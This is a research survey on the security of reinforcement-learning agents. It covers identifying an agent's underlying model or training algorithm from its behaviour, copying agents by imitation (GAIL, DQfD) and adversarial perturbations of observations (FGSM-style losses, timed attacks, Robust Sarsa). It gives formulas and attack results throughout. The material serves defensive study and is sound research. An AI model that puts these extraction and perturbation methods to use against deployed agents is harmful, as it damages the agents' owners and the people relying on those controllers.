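Chance accuracy is about 0.07 with 14 models and 0.17 with six, so a change of harness removed nearly all the classifier's ability to identify the model. Training on both harnesses restored most of the accuracy, but only for harnesses included in its training data. A different code library could have a similar effect on algorithm identification, so the reliance on OpenAI Baselines matters.

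Lugoloobi and colleagues also checked whether skill explained their results. They found almost no correlation between how many questions a model answered correctly and how easy it was to identify ($r = 0.14$). This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a classifier that used skill could identify the best and worst models but confuse the average ones, which could also give a correlation near zero. Comparing two models with similar skill is more informative. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 answered 63% and 65% of the questions correctly, but their F1 scores were 0.97 and 0.78, so something other than skill made Qwen3.5-27B easier to identify.

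A classifier that accurately identifies the agents it was trained on may still fail to recognise when an agent belongs to none of its known classes. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by leaving each model out of the training data in turn and measuring how well the classifier could flag it as unknown. They used AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a random recording from the unknown model as less familiar than a random one from a known model, so 0.5 is chance. Most models scored above 0.60. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, scored between 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four tasks, which means the classifier tended to rate its recordings as more familiar than those of known models.

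Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, found a similar gap with coding agents. Their system, LIDAR, sets an agent small programming tasks and records how it checks its work, recovers from a failed test and handles a test that contradicts its instructions. With 24 known models, LIDAR named the right one in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the harness. In the open-set test, which used 16 known models and four unknown ones, it accepted and correctly named 71% to 76% of samples from the known models and wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of those from the unknown ones. The average of the correct naming and correct rejection rates was about 80%. Wang and colleagues trained a separate version for each harness and did not test LIDAR on a harness outside its training data.

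In some studies, each class combines a model with the software around it. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, reports 85.7% accuracy in attributing coding runs to agents, against a chance level of 11.1%. That level implies nine classes, though the study lists ten agents. Claude 3.5 appears twice, in two different scaffolds. One of these, Agentless, follows the same 13-step routine every time, so a classifier can recognise it without any knowledge of the model. Keeping all runs of the same task on one side of the train-test split changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the classifier was not simply memorising tasks.

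Oderinwale also compared a model with a smaller one trained to imitate its recorded runs. Their behaviour differed about half as much as that of other pairs of models, so two agents can behave alike because one copied the other, regardless of how the original was trained.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, report 100% accuracy in distinguishing six web agents from one another, from humans and from conventional crawlers. Three of the six ran on the same language model, so the classifier must have separated those by their software. The classifier also used network data, such as the headers each program sends with its requests, which a recording of actions would not contain.

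A further reason not to apply these figures to algorithm identification is that it needs a different test. A classifier trained to recognise GPT-5.4 will be used on that same model, so it is reasonable to test it on new recordings from the model. A classifier for PPO, however, will be used on agents that someone else trained from different starting weights. It has to recognise what those agents share, which can only be tested on agents that are absent from the training data.

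### How to design a fair test

A fair test would first put all of an agent's recordings in either the training set or the test set. The precision of the accuracy estimate then depends mainly on the number of test agents, and adding recordings of each agent helps much less than adding agents. If the classifier names 8 of 10 test agents correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. With 40 correct out of 50, the range narrows to 66% to 90%.

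The agents should come from several code libraries, with one library kept entirely for testing. Within each library, the researchers would vary the settings at random, including the entropy bonus and whether the finished agent samples its actions. They could also run a control based on the result of Huang and colleagues, training one set of agents with A2C and another with PPO on matching settings and independent random seeds. Apart from chance variation, no classifier should tell the two sets apart with better than 50% accuracy on new agents. If one does, it must be using a difference between the sets other than the algorithm.

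The researchers could match the agents' skill by saving agents throughout training and selecting those with similar scores from each algorithm. They could then measure how much information about skill remains by training a simple classifier on only the score and episode length. If that classifier reached 40% accuracy with five algorithms, an LSTM with 45% accuracy would be only a small improvement.

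The candidates should include at least two algorithms from each family, and some targets should use algorithms missing from the training data. The test could follow Wang and colleagues, who used four unknown models to develop the rule for rejecting unfamiliar samples and four different ones for the final test. For example, it might use ACER agents to set the threshold and keep TRPO and REINFORCE agents for the final test. The study should report the rates of correct naming and wrong acceptance separately, because a stricter threshold lowers both. In one variant of LIDAR, wrong acceptances fell to 2.5%, but the share of known samples correctly named fell to 59%.

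Such a test needs 750 agents per game, 50 for each combination of five known algorithms and three libraries, plus more for the unknown algorithms. Chen and colleagues used 250. Training the extra agents would take considerable time in Pong but little in CartPole, where an agent can be trained in minutes.

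## Copying an agent once its algorithm is known

Chen and colleagues' attack first identifies the target agent's algorithm, then builds a copy of the agent from observations of its behaviour. This second step is called model extraction. They treat it as imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert, in this case the target agent. Many imitation methods train the copy with a reinforcement learning algorithm, here called the learner. Chen and colleagues choose a learner that matches the target's algorithm because they expect it to produce a better copy.

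### What counts as a copy

A copy can match the target's score or its behaviour. Chen and colleagues call the first accuracy extraction and the second fidelity extraction, which includes reproducing the target's mistakes. A competitor may need only to match the score, but someone who wants to predict the target's next move needs to match its behaviour. Neither aim requires recovering the target's weights, which observations could not determine anyway because different weights can produce the same outputs.

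Their definition combines the two aims. Let $a_i^*$ be the target's action in state $s_i$ and $a_i$ the copy's. An attack is a $(\delta,\xi)$-extraction if, for every sequence of states $s_1,\dots,s_T$,

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}\sum_i r(s_i,a_i^*) - \mathbb{E}\sum_i r(s_i,a_i)\Big| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[d(A^*,A)\big] \le \xi$$

where $A^*$ and $A$ are the two agents' sequences of actions, and $d$ measures the distance between their probability distributions.

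Their theorem concerns an attacker who has an imitation algorithm that keeps this distance below some number $\epsilon$. The attacker can then carry out a $(\delta,\xi)$-extraction under three conditions:

- The attacker and the imitation algorithm search the same hypothesis class, the set of functions from which a learning procedure picks its answer.
- On the steps where the copy and the target act differently, the copy could collect less than $\delta$ in total reward.
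- $\epsilon$ is no larger than $\xi$. The printed theorem has this inequality the other way round, but the proof needs it in this direction, and the experiments set the two numbers equal.

The bound on the distance follows directly from the third condition. The two agents receive the same reward wherever they act alike, so their rewards can differ only on the remaining steps, and the second condition limits the reward from those steps.

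The theorem therefore assumes a working imitation algorithm and does not show how to get one. It also compares the two agents on the same states, although a copy that acts differently soon reaches different states. In CartPole, for example, every step earns 1 point whatever the agent does, so on a fixed sequence of states any two agents collect equal rewards, and even a random policy meets the reward condition with $\delta = 0$. In a real episode, a few wrong pushes can topple the pole and end the game. The useful evidence on reward comes from the experiments, in which the copies played the games themselves.

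### Training a copy to fool a discriminator

The simplest way to imitate an agent is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action from the state, as an image classifier predicts a label. Its main weakness is that once the copy makes a mistake, it may reach states that the recordings of the expert don't cover, where further mistakes become more likely (Barde, Pineau and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*). A copy that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has a 13% chance of getting through 200 steps without one.

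Chen and colleagues used generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which lets the copy act in the environment while it learns. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the copy's behaviour from the target's. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the copy in the environment and record its states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator on these recordings and on the target's. Its output $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the target.
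3. Give the copy a reward for each step that rises with $D(s,a)$, such as $-\log(1-D(s,a))$.
4. Update the copy with a reinforcement learning algorithm to increase this reward.

The discriminator and the copy have opposite aims:

$$\min_\pi \max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the target's policy and $\pi$ the copy's. Let $\rho^*(s,a)$ be the share of the target's recorded steps that consist of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\rho(s,a)$ the same share for the copy. The best possible discriminator is

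$$D(s,a) = \frac{\rho^*(s,a)}{\rho^*(s,a)+\rho(s,a)}$$

If a pair makes up 3% of the target's steps and 1% of the copy's, $D$ is 0.75 and the copy earns a reward of 1.39 for it. If the shares are reversed, $D$ is 0.25 and the reward is 0.29. The copy therefore increases the share of pairs it has produced too rarely, until its shares match the target's and $D$ is 0.5 for every pair.

Putting the best discriminator back into the objective gives $d_{JS}(\rho,\rho^*) - \log 4$. The first term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

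$$d_{JS}(\rho,\rho^*) = d_{KL}\Big(\rho\,\Big\|\,\frac{\rho+\rho^*}{2}\Big) + d_{KL}\Big(\rho^*\,\Big\|\,\frac{\rho+\rho^*}{2}\Big)$$

where $d_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. (Many authors halve the sum, but Chen and colleagues do not.) GAIL minimises this divergence minus a regularisation term, usually an entropy bonus for the copy.

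The target's algorithm matters only in step 4, where the attacker picks a learner. The four steps don't use the game's own reward, but Chen and colleagues use it afterwards. They stop GAIL after 100 iterations, compare the copy's reward with the target's, and start another cycle if the copy falls short.

### Copies of CartPole agents

Chen and colleagues tested copying in CartPole, with PPO and DQN as learners. They repeated the process 30 times and compared the copies' rewards. They also followed a PPO learner through several cycles of copying a PPO agent and an ACER agent.

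| Target agent | Learner | Did the copy reach the target's reward? |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | PPO | Often |
| PPO | DQN | Rarely |
| DQN | DQN | Often |
| DQN | PPO | Rarely |
| ACER | PPO | Never, over several cycles |

Even training a copy with the target's own algorithm did not succeed every time. In the PPO run examined, the first copy fell short of the target's reward, but the second reached it. The reported 100% accuracy is therefore for the best of several attempts.

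To measure how closely the copy matched the target, they showed both the same states, drew 100 actions from each and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence. When both the target and the copy used PPO, the divergence was below 0.05 on 97% of states, which was similar to the result of comparing the target with itself. Copies of the DQN agent also chose nearly the same actions as the original.

A copy with a divergence of 0.05 can still behave somewhat differently from its target. For example, if the target pushes left 50% of the time and the copy does so 71% of the time, the formula above, with natural logarithms, gives a divergence of 0.047.

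Chen and colleagues also compared the target with a shadow agent that shared its algorithm but had not learned from it. The divergence was often much higher than for the copy trained by imitation, and they conclude that two agents from one algorithm family can behave quite differently in the same environment. Someone who knows the algorithm therefore still needs recordings of the target to copy it closely. The result also casts doubt on the idea that a copy resembles its target because they share an algorithm, since the shadow agent shared it too and differed from the copy in not having imitated the target.

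The paper does not report fidelity for the mismatched copies. A DQN learner's copy of a PPO agent may have scored badly and still chosen the same action as the target in most states, because in CartPole a few wrong pushes at critical moments are enough to make the pole fall.

### Does the learner have to match the target?

Chen and colleagues justify the match by their theorem, reading its condition that both sides share a hypothesis class as a requirement to use the same training algorithm. But a hypothesis class is the set of functions that a training algorithm searches, and different algorithms can search the same set. In their CartPole experiments, the default networks for PPO, A2C, ACER and ACKTR all had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. If the copy used this network too, the PPO learner and the ACER target had the same set of possible policies. That pair never succeeded even though it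 met the theorem's condition, so the condition can't explain the failure.

GAIL's objective does not depend on how the target was trained either. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)*, restate a known result: under mild conditions, each distribution over states and actions belongs to exactly one policy. An observer can recover that policy by division:

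$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}$$

If an agent spends 20% of its steps in some state, pushing left there on 15% of all steps and right on 5%, it pushes left in that state with probability 15/20 = 0.75. A copy that matches the target's distribution over states and actions therefore has the same policy, whichever algorithm trained it.

DQN and PPO differ in the policies they can express. A DQN agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value cannot reproduce a PPO agent that pushes left 90% of the time in some state. Its divergence from the PPO agent in that state would be at least 0.07. A PPO network can imitate a DQN agent arbitrarily closely by widening the gap between its action scores, but this may take long training, and an entropy bonus works against it. This difference could explain some of the difficulty in copying between the two, but the cause would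 be how the agents choose actions, which an observer can investigate with the repeated-state test without naming an algorithm. It would not explain the ACER result, since ACER and PPO agents both normally sample their actions.

Another possible cause is that the learner had trouble with imitation itself. The copy's reward changes whenever the discriminator does, and Sun, Devlin and colleagues warn that this can make actor-critic algorithms converge slowly or diverge. Barde and colleagues describe the combination of adversarial training and reinforcement learning as unstable and brittle. With a limit of 100 iterations, a learner that needed more time would look the same as one that could not copy the target.

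However, general weakness in one learner can't fully explain these results. PPO succeeded on the PPO target and failed on the DQN target, while DQN did the opposite, so the targets also made a difference. But Chen and colleagues describe only one target of each kind in these tests, and they found that two agents trained with the same algorithm can behave quite differently. The PPO learner could have failed to copy the ACER agent because that particular agent was unusual, for reasons unrelated to ACER.

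Other research on imitation doesn't settle whether it helps to train the copy with the expert's algorithm. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used a method related to GAIL to copy SAC agents on four simulated robotics tasks, with five random seeds. A SAC learner improved faster than a PPO learner and ended with higher rewards, close to the expert's. The paper attributes this to SAC itself and its repeated policy updates, though matching the expert's algorithm could also explain it. All the experts were SAC agents, so the experiment can't show whether PPO would have done better on a PPO expert.

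The D2-Imitation results are evidence against a strict need to match the learner's algorithm to the target's. The method trains a deterministic policy, and it outperformed many adversarial methods on several control tasks, whether the experts acted deterministically or sampled their actions. The learner's other settings may also matter. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to examine over 50 design choices in adversarial imitation. Five pairings of target and learner in one small game are only slight evidence that the target's algorithm should determine the learner's.

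A better experiment would copy several targets per algorithm, use the same network for every copy, and train each learner until it stopped improving. It would also run each target with and without sampling. If PPO learners still failed to copy ACER targets but could copy PPO targets with similar scores, the case for matching the learner's algorithm to the target's would be much stronger.

### Copying without identifying the algorithm

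In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) imitated DQN, A2C and PPO agents in CartPole before Chen and colleagues presented what they call the first model extraction attack on deep reinforcement learning. Behzadan and Hsu used the same learner for all three agents, deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), which starts from recordings of an expert and then continues with its own experience.

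DQfD adds a term to the usual Q-learning loss that favours the expert's action $a_E$:

$$\max_a\big[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

The margin $l$ is zero for the target's action and, in these experiments, 0.8 for any other. Suppose the network gives the target's action a Q-value of 1.0 and the alternative 0.5. The loss is then 0.5 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.3, and it reaches zero once the target's action leads by 0.8. Plain Q-learning does not train the network to produce such a gap, so the copy's Q-values partly reflect which actions the target chooses.

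Behzadan and Hsu gave the learner 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 observations of each target, including the rewards. They stopped training after 100,000 steps, which they say is too few to converge to an optimal policy in CartPole. The copies were still good enough to compute attacks on all three kinds of agent. An unfinished copy from a mismatched learner can therefore be useful, but the experiment does not show that it is faithful, because Behzadan and Hsu did not report how often the copies agreed with their targets.

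Barde and colleagues removed the reinforcement learning step altogether, and with it the choice of learner. Their discriminator consists of two policies, the one that produced the copy's latest recordings, $\pi_G$, and a new one, $\tilde\pi$, that training adjusts. For a recorded sequence $\tau$,

$$D(\tau) = \frac{\prod_t \tilde\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\prod_t \tilde\pi(a_t|s_t) + \prod_t \pi_G(a_t|s_t)}$$

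The probabilities of the environment's changes appear in every term, so they cancel out. If, at a single decision, the target pushes left with probability 0.8 and the copy with probability 0.5, the best discriminator gives a left push a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62, of coming from the target. The formula produces that number only if $\tilde\pi$ pushes left with probability 0.8. Training the discriminator therefore yields the target's policy directly, and $\tilde\pi$ becomes the next copy. Barde and colleagues report that the method outperformed prevalent imitation methods on a variety of tasks with discrete and continuous actions.

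In *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, Sajid, Shen and Shoukry describe an attacker who doesn't know the algorithm but knows approximately what the reward is and how the environment behaves. They assume that training stopped at a local or global maximum of the expected reward, where its gradient with respect to the controller's weights is zero. Before observing the target, the attacker estimates this gradient across the space of possible weights and uses a constraint solver to list candidate controllers whose weights make it close to zero. The attacker then keeps the candidates whose actions stay within a chosen tolerance of the target's.

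They tested the method on two PPO controllers, running the second stage 25 times for each with 150 observations per run.

| Task | Candidates before observation | Candidates left, range | Candidates left, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2,047 | 1–13 | 4.24 |
| Mountain car | 9,136 | 2–23 | 6.13 |

The pendulum result is precise. In the run shown in detail, one of the two remaining candidates stayed within 0.037 of the target's action in states sampled from the whole state space. For the mountain car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the tolerance was much looser, at 0.55. In the run shown, one of the three remaining candidates agreed with the target on every observation but exceeded the tolerance in other states.

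The search was possible because the pendulum controller had only 11 weights. The method begins by sampling the weights on a grid, and even ten values per weight would give $10^{11}$ combinations for that controller, whereas a CartPole network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has more than 4,000 weights. The guarantee also depends on the target being at a maximum of the reward the attacker assumes, and training that stopped early or used an entropy bonus may not reach one.

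The more recent *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) uses only recorded demonstrations of safe behaviour to infer a safety constraint, and trains a policy as part of that inference. The attacker then computes perturbations using this policy in place of the target. The attacker does not query the target while building the policy, and does not identify the target's algorithm.

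An attacker who prefers GAIL can also try every learner and keep the best copy. Chen and colleagues estimate that copying an agent takes about as much work as training a new one, and that the right learner usually succeeds within a couple of cycles. Two cycles with each of five learners would take 10 training runs per target. Identifying the algorithm first would take 250 runs to train the shadow agents, then two runs per target to make the copy. Identification therefore needs fewer runs overall only if the attacker has at least 32 targets on the same task, even if the classifier never makes a mistake. Starting the copy from a suitable shadow agent, as Chen and colleagues suggest, would speed up the imitation and lower that number somewhat.

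The attacker also has 250 competent shadow agents before the copying begins, which weakens the commercial motive for the attack. A competitor who only wants a good score could use one of these agents, unless the target plays better than all of them. If it doesn't, a copy is mainly useful to someone who needs the target's particular behaviour, to predict its moves or to find inputs that mislead it.

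## How attacks on an agent's observations depend on its algorithm

An attacker who has the target's weights can compute perturbations directly and doesn't need a copy of the agent. The algorithm still affects which loss the attacker should use, how large a perturbation has to be, and whether the agent has a value function that can guide the attack.

### Choosing the loss

For an image classifier, the loss in the fast gradient sign method can use the correct label, but nobody labels the right move in Pong. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, therefore assume that the agent plays well and treat its own favourite action as the correct one. For a stochastic policy, such as that of an A3C or TRPO agent, the loss is the cross-entropy

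$$J(x) = -\log \pi(a^*|x)$$

where $a^*$ is the most probable action for the unaltered input. Raising this loss makes the agent less likely to take that action.

The same loss doesn't work on a DQN agent, which gives the action with the highest Q-value a probability of 1. A tiny change to the input almost never changes that probability, so the gradient is zero except where two actions tie. Huang and colleagues instead compute the loss from a softmax of the Q-values. They use the softmax only to compute the perturbation, and the agent still picks the action with the highest Q-value.

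Let $z_a$ be the score of action $a$, which is a Q-value for DQN. In both cases the gradient is

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{b \neq a^*} \pi(b|x)\,\big(\nabla_x z_b - \nabla_x z_{a^*}\big)$$

so the perturbation mostly favours the alternatives to which the softmax gives the highest probability. In the earlier example with Q-values of 10.2, 10.1 and 9.9, the second and third actions have weights of 0.34 and 0.28, and the perturbation favours both. If the developer had multiplied every reward by 10, the weights would be 0.26 and 0.04, and the perturbation would favour mainly the second action.

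An attacker with a value function $Q(s,a)$ can also look for an altered observation that makes the agent take the action with the lowest value in the true state. A DQN agent has such a function, but a PPO or TRPO agent usually has only a state-value function $V(s)$.

### How large the perturbation must be

Let $g(x)$ be the action gap for the input $x$. If the attacker adds a small perturbation $\delta$, the gap becomes approximately

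$$g(x+\delta) \approx g(x) + \nabla_x g \cdot \delta$$

Suppose no input may change by more than $\epsilon$. The gap shrinks most when every input moves by the full $\epsilon$ against the sign of its gradient, which reduces the gap by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. That sum is the L1 norm, $\|\nabla_x g\|_1$. The action changes when the gap reaches zero, so the smallest perturbation that changes it is about

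$$\epsilon_{\min} \approx \frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla_x g\|_1}$$

For a hypothetical agent with a gap of 0.1 and a gradient norm of 50, a perturbation of 0.1/50 = 0.002 is enough to change the action. A second hypothetical agent, with a gap of 3 and a norm of 300, needs 3/300 = 0.01. That perturbation is five times as large because the second agent's gap is 30 times as large but only six times as sensitive to the input. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the two perturbations are about 0.5 and 2.6 of the 255 steps between black and white in an 8-bit image.

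Under this formula, the scale of the Q-values does not by itself make an agent vulnerable. Multiplying every Q-value by 10 raises a gap of 0.1 to 1 and a norm of 50 to 500, so the ratio stays at 0.002.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant over the perturbation, which is less likely when the perturbation is large. The second-best action may also not be the easiest to reach, so an attacker can calculate the ratio for every alternative action and target the one with the smallest ratio.

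Making an agent choose its second-best move once often does little harm, but an attacker who alters every observation can cause many small mistakes in a row, which can lose the game.

### Comparing DQN with policy-gradient agents

Huang and colleagues made the first comparison of this kind, training DQN, TRPO and A3C agents with the same network architecture on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In many cases, a perturbation of 0.001 per input cut the score by half or more. DQN agents were more susceptible than TRPO or A3C agents, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

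A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image, so rounding to 8 bits would remove it. An attacker would have to alter the numbers after that rounding, just before they enter the network. Huang and colleagues also tested perturbations that make the same total change but concentrate it in a few inputs. At 0.001 per input, the total for 28,224 inputs is about 28, enough to turn 28 of them from black to white. These concentrated perturbations did the most damage. In one Pong example, the perturbation added a fake ball below the real one.

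Huang and colleagues trained five agents for each game and algorithm, then kept at most three whose scores were within 80% of the best. Some combinations, such as A3C in Seaquest, had only one. They also didn't match the agents' scores across algorithms. Each reported score is an average over ten runs, which reduces the noise from individual games but not the differences between agents.

Part of the difference between DQN and the other two could also come from how the agents choose actions. A DQN agent takes the action with the highest score, so a perturbation does not change its choice until another action scores higher. An agent that samples its actions changes gradually. With two actions and a score gap of 3, it takes the higher-scoring action with probability 0.95. A perturbation that halves the gap lowers this probability to 0.82, and one that closes the gap lowers it to 0.5.

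Sun and colleagues thought that DQN's training leaves small action gaps. To test this, they tried to push a DQN agent playing Pong towards randomly chosen actions and a classifier of small photographs towards randomly chosen labels. With changes limited to 0.005 per input, they succeeded every time with the DQN agent and 15% of the time with the classifier.

The two networks had similar architectures, but a photograph in that dataset normally has 3,072 input numbers, while a Pong observation has 28,224. More inputs can mean a larger gradient norm, so the DQN agent might have been easier to attack even if the gaps had been equally large. Sun and colleagues suggest that the small networks usually used in reinforcement learning are another cause, but this would affect policy-gradient agents too.

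Their main experiments were designed to compare attacks, but they also provide better evidence for comparing DQN with actor-critic agents. In three Atari games, the DQN and A2C agents had similar scores before the attack. The table shows their scores under the cross-entropy attack and under PA-AD, a stronger method that Sun and colleagues introduced. PA-AD uses reinforcement learning to decide which way to push the agent's choice at each step, so it can plan ahead.

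| Game and agent | Score without attack | Limit per input | Cross-entropy attack | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 21 | 0.0002 | −10 | −21 |
| Pong, A2C | 20 | 0.0005 | −4 | −13 |
| Alien, DQN | 1,623 | 0.00075 | 819 | 256 |
| Alien, A2C | 1,615 | 0.001 | 1,062 | 507 |
| Tutankham, DQN | 227 | 0.00075 | 30 | 0 |
| Tutankham, A2C | 258 | 0.001 | 139 | 71 |

In all three games, A2C lost less than DQN even though the attacker could make larger changes. Differences in skill can't explain this, although they might explain the results of the random-noise tests on the Atari collection. A2C lost a larger share of its score to the cross-entropy attack in Seaquest and RoadRunner, but the limits on the attacker's changes were ten times those for DQN in Seaquest and four times in RoadRunner, so these results don't show which algorithm was more vulnerable. Each score is an average over 1,000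 episodes, which again is little help in judging how much separately trained agents differ.

### Attacking at the right moment

An attacker who alters every observation wastes much of the effort on moments when the agent's choice hardly matters. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin et al., 2017) introduced a strategically timed attack, which alters observations only when the agent strongly prefers one action. In five Atari games, it significantly reduced the scores of DQN and A3C agents while attacking at only 25% of the time steps.

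Strength of preference means different things for different algorithms. Suppose the attacker measures it as the difference between the highest and lowest action probabilities, which for DQN are computed as a softmax of the Q-values, and strikes when the difference exceeds 0.5. A policy-gradient agent with probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 has a difference of 0.92, so the attacker strikes. A DQN agent facing the same choice with Q-values of 10.2, 10.1 and 9.9 has a difference of only 0.10, so the attacker waits. If the developer had multiplied the DQN agent's rewards by 10, the difference would be 0.67 and the attacker would strike, even though the agent would behave the same way.

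The attacker can avoid this problem by setting a separate threshold for each agent, for example so that a quarter of the agent's time steps exceed it. Even then, a DQN agent's preferences better indicate how much reward depends on the choice of action, because its Q-values, unlike a policy's action scores, estimate future reward.

When an agent strongly prefers one action, its action gap is usually large, so the moments when a mistake would do the most harm may also require the largest perturbations. In the earlier example, an attacker limited to perturbations of 0.005 could change the action of the agent with a gap of 0.1 but not that of the agent with a gap of 3.

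Lin and colleagues also devised an "enchanting" attack, which tries to bring the agent to a state the attacker chooses. It predicts future frames, plans actions that lead to that state, and computes perturbations to make the agent take those actions. In three of the five games, the attack brought the agent to the chosen state within 40 steps more than 70% of the time.

### Attacks that use a value function

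For an agent with continuous actions, an attacker with a value function $Q$ can alter the observation in repeated small steps:

$$s^{k+1} = s^k - \eta\,\mathrm{proj}\big[\nabla_{s^k} Q(s^0, \pi(s^k))\big]$$

Here $s^0$ is the true state, $s^k$ is the altered observation after $k$ steps, and $\eta$ is the step size. The projection keeps the observation within the allowed limit. $Q$ is evaluated at the true state because altering the observation changes the agent's action but not the state it is in.

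Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, point out that this attack depends heavily on the quality of the critic. It also can't use PPO's critic directly, because that critic estimates only $V(s)$. Searching for an observation with a low $V$ instead would find one that the critic rates as a bad situation, but it wouldn't necessarily make the agent act badly. For example, an observation that places a car near a wall may have a low value, yet only make the driver brake harmlessly if the car is actually safe in the middle of the road.

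Their alternative, Robust Sarsa, learns a new value function. The attacker runs the target, records its states, actions and rewards, and trains a separate network to minimise

$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q(s_i',a_i') - Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat a \text{ near } a_i}\big(Q(s_i,\hat a) - Q(s_i,a_i)\big)^2$$

The first sum is the usual SARSA error, which makes $Q$ estimate the returns of the target's own policy. The second penalises sharp changes in $Q$ between similar actions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the network may wrongly give a very low value to an action close to a good one, and the attack would then push the agent towards an action that does little harm.

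Zhang and colleagues tested this on PPO agents in three simulated robotics tasks. They also tried a maximal action difference attack, which needs no value function. It moves the agent's average action as far as possible from its original choice, relative to the spread of the policy. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes.

| Task | No attack | Random perturbation | Low $V$ from PPO's critic | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa |
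|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

In Walker2d and Humanoid, the attack through PPO's critic did no more damage than a random perturbation. An auditor who tested the walking robot with only the first three attacks would have concluded that it was safe, but Robust Sarsa reduced its reward by 80%.

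Robust Sarsa requires the policy's weights, because the gradient passes through $\pi$, but not the original critic. It also needs continuous actions, so that small changes in the observation produce small changes in the action. The algorithm matters much less. Zhang and colleagues designed the attack for both PPO and DDPG, an actor-critic method with a deterministic policy, so an attacker who has the weights and can record the agent's rewards gains little from knowing which of the two trained the agent.

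Being able to use the agent's own Q-function does not guarantee a stronger attack. Sun and colleagues attacked DQN agents in seven Atari games, either by making the agent's preferred action less likely or by steering the agent towards the action with the lowest Q-value. The first method did more damage in six of the seven games. In Pong, it reduced the score from 21 to −10, while the second reduced it only to 14. A likely reason is that a small perturbation can switch the agent to its second-best action but often not to its worst, whose Q-value is too far below the best.

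### Agents that learn a model of the world

Some agents have more parts to attack. A Dreamer-type agent compresses each image into a latent state, a short list of numbers that also holds information from earlier images. It learns to predict how this state will change, then trains an actor and a critic on the futures it predicts. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four such agents on 20 simulated robotics and control tasks. They used five white-box attacks, each aimed at a different part of the agent, and counted how often each did the most damage across the 80 agent-task pairs.

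| Aim of the attack | Most damaging in |
|---|---|
| Lower the critic's value estimate | 32 of 80 |
| Spread out the action probabilities | 28 of 80 |
| Move the action probabilities away from the original ones | 12 of 80 |
| Shift the latent state | 4 of 80 |
| Make the inferred latent state disagree with the predicted one | 4 of 80 |

The success of the value attack is surprising, because a Dreamer-type agent, like PPO, doesn't use its critic to choose actions, and lowering $V$ had little effect on PPO in Walker2d and Humanoid. But the Dreamer-type agent's actor and critic take the same latent state as input, so a perturbation that distorts the critic's estimate also reaches the actor, and the agent's memory can carry the error into later steps. This would explain the difference, though the two experiments also used different tasks and observations.

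Memory may also explain the benchmark's results on timing. In four of the tasks, attacks on the first half of an episode generally did more damage than attacks on the second half. Altering every second frame still did substantial harm, but altering every fourth had little more effect than random noise. Lin and colleagues also altered a quarter of the time steps, but they chose those at which the agent had a strong preference, and did significant damage. The agents and games were different, but the contrast suggests that the timing of the altered frames matters as well as their number.

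The benchmark can't show whether world-model agents are more or less vulnerable than DQN or PPO agents, because it includes neither. Its four agents are all actor-critic methods with the same basic structure, and they differ mainly in how they learn to represent images. R2-Dreamer was the most robust on average and Dreamer-Pro the least. Part of Dreamer-Pro's poor result on the control tasks reflects weaker play, because it also had the lowest scores without an attack and the robustness measure compares every agent with the same fixed maximum. Weaker play doesn't explain its result on the robot manipulation tasks, where all four agents succeeded at least 97% of the time without an attack.

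### Whether policy-gradient training flattens input gradients

The smallest perturbation that changes an action depends on the input gradient as well as the gap, so an algorithm could make agents more robust by shrinking the gradient. Zou, Singelée and colleagues looked for this effect in image classifiers in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026). They trained one set of classifiers with ordinary labels and another with a policy gradient. In the second set, the classifier guessed a label and got a reward of 1 if it was right, and half of its guesses were random.

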